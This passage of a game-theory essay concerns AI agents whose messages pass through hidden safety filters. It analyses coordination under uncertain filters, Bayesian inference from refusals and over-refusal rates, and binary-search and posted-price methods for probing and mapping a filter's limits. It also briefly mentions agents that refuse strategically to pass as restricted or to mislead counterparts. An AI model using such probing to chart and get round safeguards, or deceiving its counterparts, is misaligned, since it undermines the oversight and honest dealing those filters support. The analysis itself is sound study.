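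However, the lack of common knowledge raises the expected loss across the five states only slightly, from 0.0333 to 0.0372. About 96% of the increase arises in states 1 and 2, where the florist's side does not know whether the alert is permitted, so the deeper gaps in knowledge add almost nothing.

Blume and Board show that this holds generally when both sides have the same payoffs. As the receiver's best guess about the available messages becomes almost certain to be right, the expected payoff loss from all remaining uncertainty falls to zero. The sender could use its messages as if their availability were common knowledge, and the receiver could respond as if its best guess were common knowledge. These two plans fail to match only when the guess is wrong. The best equilibrium must do at least as well as these plans, because with identical payoffs the best pair of plans is an equilibrium.

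The expected loss can be small overall but larger in particular states. In another example, a customer in a hardware shop wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, and may not know the phrase "bow saw". If it is common knowledge that she knows it, the best plan is worth 26/3 on average. If it is not, a customer who knows the phrase also uses it in the best equilibrium when she wants a hacksaw, and the plan is worth only 25/3, however many layers of knowledge the two have. A clerk who doubts that she knows the phrase shows her a large selection when she asks for "a saw". A customer who is unsure what the clerk knows adapts to that response, a clerk who is unsure what the customer knows adapts to her, and so on up the layers. The overall expected loss is still small because the higher layers are very unlikely in this example.

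Spare messages can solve the problem. *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) finds that players may be unable to communicate perfectly even when both know that the sender has enough messages for everything the receiver needs to learn. But they can communicate perfectly if the language is rich, meaning that the sender has many messages compared with the number of states of knowledge that, as far as the sender can tell, the receiver thinks the sender might be in. One way to understand this is that the sender can then use different messages in different states of knowledge, which tells the receiver how to read them.

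The two sides could also try to remove the uncertainty by talking about the filter first. Blume and Board point out that this might take many rounds, and that messages usually cost something. But confirmations have another problem even when they are free.

### Confirmations that get lost

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies two players who must choose a joint action when only one of them learns which game they are playing. At the loading bay, suppose the two shops can hire one large lorry together, but the bakery's filter has a 50% chance of barring joint bookings. If the filter permits joint bookings and both agents join, each gets 2. An agent that joins alone pays for the lorry and loses 3, while the other gets 0. If neither joins, both get 0. If the other agent joins with probability $x$, the expected payoff from joining is $2x - 3(1-x)$, so joining is worthwhile only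 if $x \ge 0.6$.

If joint bookings are permitted, the bakery's booking system automatically sends the florist's system a confirmation. The florist's system automatically confirms receipt, the bakery's system confirms that it received that message, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each agent sees only how many messages its own system has sent. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless confirmation in a hundred would have the same effect, even on a reliable network.

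The induction follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with numbers for the lorry:

1. If the florist's system has sent nothing, it has received nothing. Either the filter bars joint bookings or the first confirmation got lost. The probability of the first is 0.5/0.505, or 99%, so the florist's agent stays out.
2. If the bakery's system has sent one message and received no reply, either its message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that the florist's side received nothing is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or about 50.3%. In that case the florist's agent stays out, so it joins with a probability of at most 49.7%. That is below 60%, so the bakery's agent stays out too.
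3. If the florist's system has sent one message and received nothing more, there is again a 50.3% chance that its own message got lost. The bakery's agent would then be in the position described in step 2 and would stay out. The florist's agent therefore stays out.

The same argument applies to the second message on each side, then the third, and so on. If a message gets lost with probability $\varepsilon$, an agent always assigns probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is more than half, to the possibility that the other side has not received its last message. When joint bookings are permitted, the systems send 100 messages on average before one gets lost, yet neither agent ever joins.

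A single confirmation without a reply would work much better. The bakery's agent would be 99% sure that it had arrived, so joining would be worth 2 × 0.99 − 3 × 0.01 = 1.95. The florist's agent would join if it received the confirmation. The automatic replies cause the failure, because a missing reply gives each agent a reason to doubt that a message arrived when it probably did. *Communication Can Destroy Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008) gives a related example in which players who learn a fact over time acquire approximate common knowledge of it only if they do not communicate. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

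The outcome also depends on the payoffs. If a lone joiner lost only 1, joining would be worthwhile when the other agent was at least one-third likely to join. The bakery's agent could then join after sending its first confirmation, and the florist's agent after receiving it. Joining can also be an equilibrium if the loss stays at 3 but both shops bear it in full, because staying out then no longer protects an agent from the other's mistake. This is consistent with Blume and Board's result that deep gaps in knowledge do little harm when both sides have the same payoffs.

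Rubinstein's argument also requires each agent to expect the other to follow the induction however many steps it takes. An agent that expects its counterpart to treat twenty confirmations as good enough should join after a similar number. Experiments are needed to find out whether current AI agents would do so.

### When one side gains by misleading the other

In Rubinstein's game the systems send the messages automatically. If the agents choose what to send, private filters can make their messages useless. Blume and Board's *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* has an example that can also be told with the lorry. This time the lorry needs an open road, and only the bakery's agent knows whether the road is open, which it is half the time. It can send "open" or "closed", after which both agents decide at the same time whether to share the lorry or book separately. The payoffs when the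 road is open, with the bakery's first, are:

| | Florist shares | Florist books separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery shares** | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| **Bakery books separately** | 2, −10 | 1, 1 |

If the road is closed, each agent does better by booking separately whatever the other does, and each gets 1 if both book separately. When it is common knowledge that the bakery's agent can send both messages, there is an equilibrium in which it truthfully reports whether the road is open, and both agents share whenever it is.

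Suppose a filter might block one of the two messages. Both are in fact allowed, but the two sides have only finitely many layers of knowledge about this, and each further layer is less likely than the one before. The failure starts with a florist's agent that does not know whether there is a filter. If it receives "open", the sender may have been unable to send anything else. The probability that the road is open is then below 2/3, so sharing would lose the florist more than 1 on average, and the agent books separately.

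A bakery's agent that can send both messages may not know whether the florist's agent knows this. It thinks the florist's agent is probably uninformed, so it also books separately. But when the road is open, it still wants the florist to share, because it would then get 2 instead of 1. It will therefore send any message that might persuade the florist to share. A florist's agent that knows both messages are permitted, but not whether the bakery's agent is aware of this, thinks it is probably dealing with such a sender. If it shared because of the message, it would probably lose 10, so it books separately. The same reasoning applies at every further layer. In every equilibrium, both agents book separately, whatever the message and however many layers of knowledge they have.

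The collapse happens only when there is a temptation to mislead as well as gaps in knowledge. Blume and Board compare the example with one in which a sender that books separately does not care what the receiver does. In that case, communication can work once the sender knows that the receiver knows that both messages are available.

### Common p-belief and public notices

If agents needed common knowledge to coordinate, they could hardly ever do so, because almost any message has some chance of being lost. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker condition that is often sufficient. An agent $p$-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least $p$. The fact is common $p$-belief if both agents $p$-believe it, both $p$-believe that both $p$-believe it, and so on without end.

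*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) sets out a test for common $p$-belief that avoids checking all these layers one by one. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, both agents $p$-believe that it has happened. A fact is common $p$-belief exactly when some $p$-evident event has happened and both agents $p$-believe the fact whenever that event happens.

The confirmations about the lorry never produce such an event at the 60% level that joining requires. Suppose the event is that each system has sent at least ten messages. If the bakery's system has sent exactly ten, its agent thinks it more likely than not that the florist's system has sent only nine, so the event is not 0.6-evident. The same is true of any other minimum, because an agent whose system has sent exactly that many messages thinks the other system has probably sent one fewer.

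Now suppose that the supplier of the bakery's agent sends a notice directly to both sides, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting lost. An agent that receives the notice is 99% sure that the other received it too. The event that both received it is therefore 0.99-evident, and if both agents trust the notice, it is common 0.99-belief that joint bookings are permitted. If each agent joins when it receives the notice, joining is worth 1.95. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) similarly has a mediator inform both players symmetrically, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. A notice on a booking page that both agents must read works even better, because it creates common knowledge.

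If an agent has received the supplier's notice, there is only a 1% chance that the other agent has not. In a chain of confirmations, by contrast, a missing reply is a sign that something went wrong, and the agent's own message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply.

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a general condition for both agents to join. If joining is the best response whenever the other agent joins with probability at least $p$, there is an equilibrium in which both join whenever it is common $p$-belief that these are the payoffs. Staying out is also an equilibrium, so a notice makes it possible for both agents to join but does not guarantee that they will.

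More information can even reduce common $p$-belief. In one of Morris's examples, two players know only that a fact is true with a probability of, say, 99%, so the fact is common 0.99-belief. Morris then gives each player some information about the state, staggered so that each is always unsure whether the other is one step behind. The fact is then no longer common $p$-belief in any state, for any $p$ of one-half or more.

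High confidence at every separate layer isn't enough either. Morris distinguishes common $p$-belief from iterated $p$-belief, in which the first player $p$-believes the fact, $p$-believes that the second does, $p$-believes that the second $p$-believes that the first does, and so on. Each of these statements can be likely even when it is unlikely that all of them are true together. For any $p$ above one-half and below 1, Morris constructs a case in which a fact is almost always iterated $p$-belief but never common $p$-belief. So even if two agents are confident at each layer they are asked about, this doesn't prove that they can safely make a joint move.

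Common $p$-belief also limits when messages can work in the open-road example. Blume and Board show that in equilibria where the bakery's agent sends only one of the two messages, say "open", when it is going to share, the two agents can share the lorry only if the florist's agent is at least 10/11 sure that "closed" was also permitted, and if this confidence is itself common $p$-belief at that level. Otherwise "open" may have come from an agent that could not send "closed". A public list of the messages the filter permits would meet this condition if both agents trusted it, but a private assurance to the florist's agent would not.

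## What a refusal or a blocked move reveals about the filter

If the bakery doesn't publish a list of permitted messages, the florist's agent has to infer what the bakery's filter allows from which messages arrive and which don't.

### What the counterpart sees

When a filter stops a move, the counterpart may see an explicit refusal, silence or some other output that the filter permits. Under a mask, the agent never picks the barred move, so the counterpart sees an ordinary choice.

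*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful way to sort these cases. It distinguishes three methods for keeping a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, from taking unsafe actions. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be chosen at random or fixed in advance. Action projection swaps it for the closest safe action. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

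Suppose the bakery's agent offers the florist money for the nine o'clock slot. Without a filter, it is equally likely to offer any amount from $0 to $100. A filter bars offers above $60:

| How the filter works | What the florist's agent sees |
|---|---|
| Masking | Offers spread evenly from $0 to $60 |
| Replacement with a random permitted offer | Offers spread evenly from $0 to $60 |
| Projection | 40% of offers at exactly $60, the rest spread evenly below it |
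| Replacement with a fixed offer of $20 | 40% of offers at exactly $20, the rest spread evenly up to $60 |
| Dropping the message | No offer 40% of the time, otherwise offers spread evenly up to $60 |

Projection reveals the most about the filter. In ten offers, there is a 95% chance that at least two are exactly $60, which would almost never happen with a free agent that picks amounts to the cent. From this repetition, the florist learns that there is a limit and where it is. Repeated offers of $20 also suggest a filter, but $20 is unrelated to the limit.

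Under masking, no amount stands out. The florist can still suspect a filter if it knows what free agents offer, because a free agent would make ten straight offers of $60 or less only 0.6% of the time. Ten such offers raise the probability of a filter from a prior of 20% to 98%. A florist that doesn't know what free agents offer would take the low offers as a sign that the bakery is careful with money.

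Masking and random replacement look the same here only because the offers were equally likely before filtering. When they are not, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, while random replacement adds the same amount to each one's probability.

An agent that learns may leave fewer traces of its filter. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising an agent in training whenever the safety check stepped in improved its performance at balancing a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. An agent trained this way should attempt fewer barred moves, so a counterpart would see fewer replacements.

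### Labels, fallbacks and vague answers

With language models, what another agent can learn from a refusal depends largely on what the firm's software passes on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the software receives a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Another field usually gives a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. If a second model then answers, the response names both models. Users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice and a label, as the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes. But the florist's agent is not the user, so it learns of the block only if the bakery's software forwards the label, and booking software may well forward only the text.

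Even the bakery's side could miss a switch between models. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Because no model declined these requests, the replies lack the usual marker in the text, and only the model name and the usage record show the switch. Evaluators of Fable 5 had a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they had to search a separate log to find which answers came from the older model, whereas the same flag produced an outright refusal through the API.

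The florist can see some signs of a filter even when they aren't labeled. If a classifier stops the bakery's model halfway through a message, and the bakery's software forwards words as they appear, the florist receives only part of the message. A fallback to a second model also delays the reply, because the second model starts only after the first attempt has failed. A poor connection can also cause a partial message or a delay, so neither proves that there is a filter.

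Developers have also made some restrictions harder to see by training models to refuse less bluntly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older approach as teaching a model to either comply fully or refuse outright. This works badly when a request could be innocent or dangerous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can. GPT-5 therefore gives fewer hard refusals and more partial answers and redirections than the earlier model o3.

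Safe completion is a training method, not an output filter, but it makes it harder for a counterpart to tell whether a vague answer comes from a restricted agent or from one that knows nothing more. The hidden limit on Fable 5, which weakened answers about building frontier models, had the same effect. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, as Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal labels now include a category for such requests.

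### How much one refusal should change a belief

Suppose the florist's agent asks the bakery's agent for its final position on the nine o'clock slot. An agent with a filter against insisting refuses 95% of the time, because the classifier misses a few answers. An agent without the filter refuses 10% of the time for other reasons. The florist's prior is still 20%. Out of 100 agents, 19 of the 20 filtered ones refuse, and so do 8 of the 80 free ones. After a refusal, the probability of a filter is therefore

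$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.19}{0.27} \approx 0.70.$$

The calculation is often easier with odds. The prior odds of a filter are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A refusal is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely with a filter as without one. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives 2.375 to 1, which is again a probability of about 70%.

If the agent answers instead, the probability falls to 1/73, or about 1%, because only one of the 73 agents that answer has the filter.

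A second refusal may add much less than the first, because a free agent whose training or instructions led it to refuse will probably refuse the same question again. If the same 8 free agents refuse every time, the probability stays at about 70% however often the florist asks. If each refusal were independent, two of them would raise the probability to 96%.

### Four reasons to refuse

The 8 refusals from free agents can have three kinds of cause. Suppose 4 of these agents prefer not to issue ultimatums, because of their training or their owner's wishes. One can't answer because nobody has told it the bakery's final position. The other 3 could answer but refuse strategically, to keep their bargaining position private or perhaps to pass for restricted agents.

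Strategy is the easiest of these explanations to rule out, because a strategic refusal depends on what the agent stands to gain. If the florist has promised the slot to any business that states a firm need for it, an agent that could insist would benefit from doing so. If it still refuses, we can exclude the 3 strategic agents, which raises the probability of a filter to 19/24, or 79%. If we also learn that the bakery has told its agent its final position, we can rule out inability too, and the probability rises to 19/23, or 83%.

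Inability deserves more weight as an explanation for a failed move when the task is complicated. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models play a strategy game in which each sees only part of the map. The game engine rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions as illegal. In 156 cases, the model had chosen a place outside its field of view or a unit that did not exist or was not its own. In 14 more, it attacked a place where it wrongly believed there was an enemy. So 58% of the rejected actions came from mistaken beliefs about the game. Someone who knew only that these moves had failed might have attributed the failures to a restriction on the model.

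Reluctance from training is harder to distinguish from a filter, since both can persist whatever the stakes. The bakery's software can often tell them apart. According to Anthropic, a classifier's refusal carries the special label, an invalid request produces an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. The florist's agent has to use indirect evidence. If another firm's agent runs on the same model and readily states its final position, training is less likely to be the cause of the reluctance, though the two firms may have given their agents different instructions.

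Even when a filter causes a refusal, the refusal does not show which rule the filter enforces. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attachment from the florist could trigger a block that has nothing to do with the question. Filters also block more than their owners intend. Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as "intentionally broad", and Krasowski and colleagues note that a provably safe system also blocks safe actions that it cannot verify as safe. The florist can conclude that this message would not get through today, but not that the bakery meant to forbid it.

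### How often models refuse harmless requests

The 10% in the calculation was an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Published rates of unnecessary refusal vary widely, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, as *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports. But on the leaderboard RefusalBench, in a copy from May 2026, it refused 33% of the requests classed as benign. Here is what one refusal would imply at different rates, if the prior is still 20% and filtered agents still refuse 95% of the time:

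| Free agent's refusal rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability of a filter after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's test | 99% |
| 3% | Grok 4.20, RefusalBench | 89% |
| 4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, RefusalBench | 86% |
| 10% | The assumption above | 70% |
| 33% | Claude Opus 4.5, RefusalBench | 42% |

So the same refusal from the same model can be nearly conclusive evidence of an added filter or leave a filter less likely than not, depending on which test's questions are more like the florist's. Opus 4.5's unnecessary refusals in Anthropic's test were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A question about a delivery slot has little to do with any of these, so the lower refusal rate is probably closer to the true rate for such a question. If the florist asked which pesticide the bakery had used in the loading bay, a refusal would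 be much weaker evidence of an added filter.

A refusal may reveal nothing about the filter when the request is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. Opus 4.5 refused 100% of the dual-use requests on RefusalBench. If a model refuses every such request even without a filter, adding one makes no visible difference, so the florist's estimate should stay at 20%.

These rates may also include some refusals caused by filters, since a tester may reach a model through a service with its own classifiers. In that case, the rate for the model alone could be lower, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of a filter than the table suggests.

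A labelled refusal avoids some of this uncertainty, but some labels are more reliable than others. When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it charges the customer only if the block is in a category where it measures few mistaken blocks. In September 2026, these categories included biology but not cybersecurity. A biology label is therefore better evidence than a cybersecurity label that the request belonged to the category the filter was meant to stop.

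### Moves the agent never makes

A counterpart can also learn from moves that the agent could be expected to make but doesn't. If a free agent would insist half the time, as in the earlier examples, each polite opening doubles the odds of a filter, and three of them raise the probability from 20% to 67%. In general, if a free agent uses a move with probability $u$ whenever it has the chance, then after $n$ unused chances the probability of a filter is

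$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-u)^n}.$$

If a free agent would insist only one time in ten, three polite openings raise the probability of a filter from 20% to just 26%, and it takes twenty to raise it above two-thirds. A polite opening is evidence only when the agent had a reason to insist, which the bakery's agent does not have on a day with no early delivery. The retaliation filter was an extreme case, because the florist could learn nothing about it until the florist had broken the agreement.

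The formula also assumes that all free agents behave alike and choose afresh each time. Suppose instead that half of them always insist and the other half never do. The first polite opening still raises the probability to 33%, but later ones leave it there, because any free agent that opens politely once will always do so. A florist that used the formula would wrongly reach 67% after three polite openings and 97% after seven.

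Seeing an agent make a move once is far more informative than any number of occasions when it could have made the move but didn't. If the filter works perfectly, a single insistent message proves that the agent was allowed to insist at that moment. If the filter occasionally misses an insistent message, seeing one is still strong evidence that insisting isn't blocked. The absence of a move never proves that it is blocked, as long as an agent free to make it might also have held back.

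But proof that a move was permitted goes out of date. Suppose 5% of the firms without this filter install it each month. Six months after an insistent message, with no further evidence, the florist should again put the chance of a filter at about 26%. An old refusal also becomes weaker evidence, because a filter may later block less. Anthropic, for example, is working to make Fable's safeguards block fewer harmless requests.

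### Blocked moves in Kriegspiel

Kriegspiel is a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces. An umpire who sees both boards rejects illegal moves, and the player then tries another. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) notes that players learn about the opposing pieces only from captures, checks and illegal attempts. In some versions, the opponent learns from these attempts too. *Lloyd Shapley and chess with imperfect information* (Matros, 2017) reprints the game theorist's rules, which require the umpire to announce every "no". Shapley advised players to watch for the "tell-tale pattern" of an opponent's rejected moves.

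Matros describes an endgame that shows how this can work. White has a king and a pawn, and Black has only a king, on e8. Black knows that White's king is on either c6 or e6 and that White wants to move it one square forward. The move is legal from c6 but not from e6, because the two kings would then be on adjacent squares. If Black hears the referee say "no", White's king must be on e6.

Black can work this out because both players know the rules of chess and only the position is hidden. At the loading bay, the florist's agent knows the situation but not the rules that bind the bakery's agent, so it would learn about a rule from a "no". An umpire's "no" also shows that the player wasn't avoiding the move by choice, since the player attempted it. Suppose the booking site announced every blocked message. If a filtered agent tries to insist half the time and the filter catches 90% of its attempts,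 45% of filtered agents would trigger an announcement. If 1% of unfiltered agents triggered one by mistake, a single announcement would raise the probability of a filter from 20% to 92%, compared with 70% for an ordinary refusal.

Under the Cincinnati rules described in Moeser's *Kriegspiel*, both players hear everything the referee says, so a player could attempt impossible moves just to mislead the opponent. A player with few pawns left, for example, might keep trying pawn captures to suggest that there are more. The referee therefore answers "nonsense" instead of "no" if the player must know that the move is impossible. This separates real obstacles from fake ones, much as an error code separates an invalid request from a filtered one. The rule is not always easy to apply. *Kriegspiel on ICC* (Enderton, 1997) gives the example of a player who fails to move a rook two squares forward and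 then tries three. The referee has to decide whether the player should have known better.

The Internet Chess Club avoids the problem by telling only the player who attempted the move, although that player's clock keeps running. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a related game, a player gets no second try. According to *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024), a piece that runs into an opposing piece captures it and stops there, while other illegal moves become a pass. The opponent learns only of captures. These rules resemble projection and replacement with a fixed fallback, except that the opponent can't see the resulting move.

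Silence can be conclusive in Kriegspiel, although it never quite is with filters. In a problem Shapley composed in 1976, the referee makes no special announcements during the game, yet White can work out Black's last move because any other move would have caused one. At the loading bay, a polite opening would prove that an agent is filtered only if every unfiltered agent were certain to insist.

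## How a counterpart maps a filter by probing it

A counterpart can probe a filter instead of waiting for evidence about it, by making a request or an offer at least partly to see whether the other agent is able to agree. Bargainers have long tested each other's limits this way, and computer scientists have worked out how fast a seller can learn a buyer's limit and what the learning costs.

### Seven questions for 100 prices

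Suppose the florist now owns the nine o'clock slot and is selling it to the bakery. A filter stops the bakery's agent from agreeing to any price above a cap, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Assume for now that the agent says yes to every price the filter permits and that its answers aren't binding.

The florist's agent first asks whether the bakery could pay $51. A yes leaves the 50 caps from $51 to $100, and a no leaves the 50 from $1 to $50. Each further question about the middle of the remaining list roughly halves it, leaving at most 25 caps, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. Seven answers are therefore always enough, but six are sometimes too few because they can distinguish only $2^6 = 64$ caps.

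If the cap is $60, the agent answers yes to $51, no to $76, no to $64, yes to $58, no to $61 and yes to $60, so the search takes six questions. Asking about $2, then $3 and so on would take 60. A cap set to the cent has 10,000 possible values, and finding it takes at most 14 questions.

### When a probe costs something

If a yes is binding, the first yes ends the search. The florist that opened at $51 would sell at $51 and never learn that it could have had $60. It could instead start at $100 and come down a dollar at a time, but it would get 40 refusals before reaching $60, and the bakery may book a different bay long before that.

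Let $s$ be the probability that the talks survive a refusal, and suppose the cap is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The florist has no other use for the slot. If it knows only that the cap is below $h$, its best next price is a fixed share $a$ of $h$. The bakery can pay that price with probability $1-a$. Otherwise, if the talks survive, the florist faces the same problem with $ah$ in place of $h$. Its expected revenue is therefore $wh$, where

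$$w = a(1-a) + s a^2 w.$$

The best share is $a = (1-\sqrt{1-s})/s$, which gives $w = a/2$.

| Chance that a refusal ends the talks | Prices to try | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | From $100 down in tiny steps | $50 |
| 10% | $76, $58, $44 and so on | $38 |
| 50% | $59, $34, $20 and so on | $29 |
| 100% | $50 only | $25 |

With a 10% risk and a cap of $60, the florist gets a refusal at $76 and, if the talks continue, a sale at $58. It then knows only that the cap is between $58 and $76. A florist that sells only once doesn't need a more exact figure.

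### A fixed cap over many days

If the florist sells the slot every morning, it can use what it learns today to set tomorrow's price. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) calls this kind of problem "earning while learning". Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton analysed it in a 2003 paper on the value of knowing a demand curve. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits that paper with starting the study of how sellers learn from posted prices.

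Kleinberg and Leighton measure a seller's performance by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with a seller that knew the right price from the start. If the cap is fixed at $60, the florist loses $60 with each refusal but only $4 with a sale at $56. It should therefore be more willing to ask too little than too much, but halving doesn't account for this difference.

Their search for a fixed valuation, as Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, set it out, creeps upwards and becomes finer after each refusal. Prices run from 0 to 1, and $T$ is the number of rounds:

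1. Start with the interval from $a = 0$ to $b = 1$ and a step of $\varepsilon = 1/2$.
2. Offer $a+\varepsilon$, $a+2\varepsilon$ and so on until the buyer refuses.
3. Keep the interval between the last accepted price and the refused one, and replace $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2$.
4. Repeat until the interval is shorter than $1/T$, then charge its lower end for all remaining rounds.

Suppose the florist sells on 250 days and the cap is $60. The bakery accepts $50, refuses $100 and $75, accepts $56.25 and refuses $62.50. The florist then raises its price from $56.25 in steps of 39 cents, and the bakery accepts nine more prices before it refuses $60.16. The florist charges $59.77, the highest price accepted, for the other 235 days. The four refusals cost it $240 and selling below the cap costs it about $85, so it loses $325 out of a possible $15,000.

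Halving happens to do about as well at this cap, also with four refusals. At a cap of $50.20, however, halving gets seven refusals, while the search with shrinking steps still gets only four. The gap widens with more rounds. Over a million rounds, halving can produce about 20 refusals, and the other search produces at most six. The regret of the search with shrinking steps grows only in proportion to $\log \log T$, and Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no algorithm can beat that rate against every possible valuation.

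This result fits a mechanical cap well because the limit does not change, the response depends only on today's price, and the florist loses very little by searching for the limit.

### Wrong answers and moving limits

A single classifier mistake can mislead a halving search. Suppose the bakery can pay $60, but a mistaken block makes the answer at $51 a no. The florist then never asks above $50. It gets a yes to every other question and settles on a cap of $50, just below the price that failed. That pattern is a reason to ask about $51 again.

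If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 70% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 95% but takes 21 questions. As with repeated refusals, repetition helps only if the errors are independent. Otherwise the florist has to reword the question, and the new wording may trigger a different rule.

The limit can also move, for example if the bakery's filter ties the cap to the previous day's takings. Kleinberg and Leighton's second setting covers valuations that vary at random around an unknown pattern. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports that they showed no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in that setting. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by ten, but raises $\log_2 \log_2 T$ by only about 16%. So a florist facing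 a moving cap keeps losing money on probes after the point where a fixed cap would have left almost nothing to learn.

### Boundaries with many dimensions

Halving works on a price cap because prices have an order. If the filter permits $60, it also permits every lower price, so the florist doesn't need to test those. If the filter instead allows a higher price for an earlier slot, the boundary between permitted and barred deals is a line on a chart of price against time. If the line is straight, the florist needs two points on it and can find each by halving. With a third term, such as the size of the van, the boundary is a plane and the florist needs three points.

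A filter without such an order is much harder to map. If ten features of a message can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. A filter could block any set of these combinations, so in the worst case the florist would have to try them all.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, solved a related problem with straight boundaries in 2009. They study a Stackelberg game in which the leader commits to visible probabilities but does not know the follower's payoffs. One of their games shows why the leader would want to locate a boundary exactly. The leader's payoff comes first:

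| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to D, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing each action half the time, the follower is just willing to play R, and the leader averages 3.5. But if the leader plays D even slightly less than half the time, the follower plays L and the leader's average drops to about 1.5.

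With more actions, the leader's possible mixtures form a space that divides into regions, one for each response. The algorithm first tries random mixtures until it has seen every response whose region is not too small. At first, it treats each response as possible anywhere. Wherever two responses still seem possible, it tests a mixture in the overlap, then repeatedly halves the distance between that mixture and one known to produce a different response until it finds a point on a boundary. It finds enough neighbouring points to determine the whole boundary, then repeats the process until no overlaps remain.

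If the leader has $d$ actions, the follower has $k$, the smallest region that counts takes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the space, and $L$ measures the precision required, the number of tests is of the order of

$$\frac{k \log k}{\varepsilon} + d k^2 L.$$

The first term is the number of tests needed to find every region, and the second is the number needed to trace the boundaries. A small region takes many tests to find, so a response that the follower gives only in rare circumstances can stay hidden for a long time. Later work has reduced the number of tests in special cases. For security games, in which a defender spreads guards over $n$ targets, *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* reports a method whose number of tests grows with $n^3$, compared with $n^{6.5}$ for an earlier method.

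A filter shows up in such a search as a gap in the filtered agent's responses. In the delivery game with the afternoon slot, a free bakery's response depends on how often the florist insists, while a bakery that cannot insist always yields. The florist could therefore tell them apart by visibly committing to yield for one morning, but it might get only the afternoon slot if the bakery turned out to be free.

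A follower might try to mislead the leader. Letchford and colleagues exclude this by assuming that either the leader meets a new follower each round or the follower cares only about the current round. Some AI agents may care only about the current round. An agent that starts each booking with no record of earlier ones, and is instructed only to get today's slot, has no reason to refuse a price worth paying.

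### A responder that refuses on purpose

A mechanical filter gives the same answer no matter how the counterpart will use it, but the agent behind the filter may take that use into account. For example, the agent can refuse a price that the filter would permit, in the hope of getting a lower one tomorrow.

Suppose the slot is worth $60 to the bakery, the same as the cap. The florist searches for the cap by halving and first asks for $50. If the bakery's agent refuses, it gives up a $10 gain today. But the florist then thinks the cap is below $50, so the bakery will gain more than $10 on every later day that it buys. The next price is $25, already less than half the cap, and the agent can refuse that too.

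Kleinberg and Leighton's third setting includes hostile buyers, but they cannot react to what the seller does. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a single buyer who returns every round, knows the seller's algorithm and plans accordingly. They were motivated by online advertising, where an exchange may offer the same advertiser thousands of ad spaces a day with no rival bidder.

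Amin and colleagues show that the usual measure of regret is useless here. If the buyer accepts only prices below $5, an ordinary learning algorithm ends up charging just under $5, and a better learning algorithm gets there sooner. Its regret is small because no fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaved like that. They therefore compare the seller's revenue with what a truthful buyer would have paid.

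By this measure, the result depends on the buyer's patience. Let $\gamma$ be the buyer's discount factor and

$$T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}.$$

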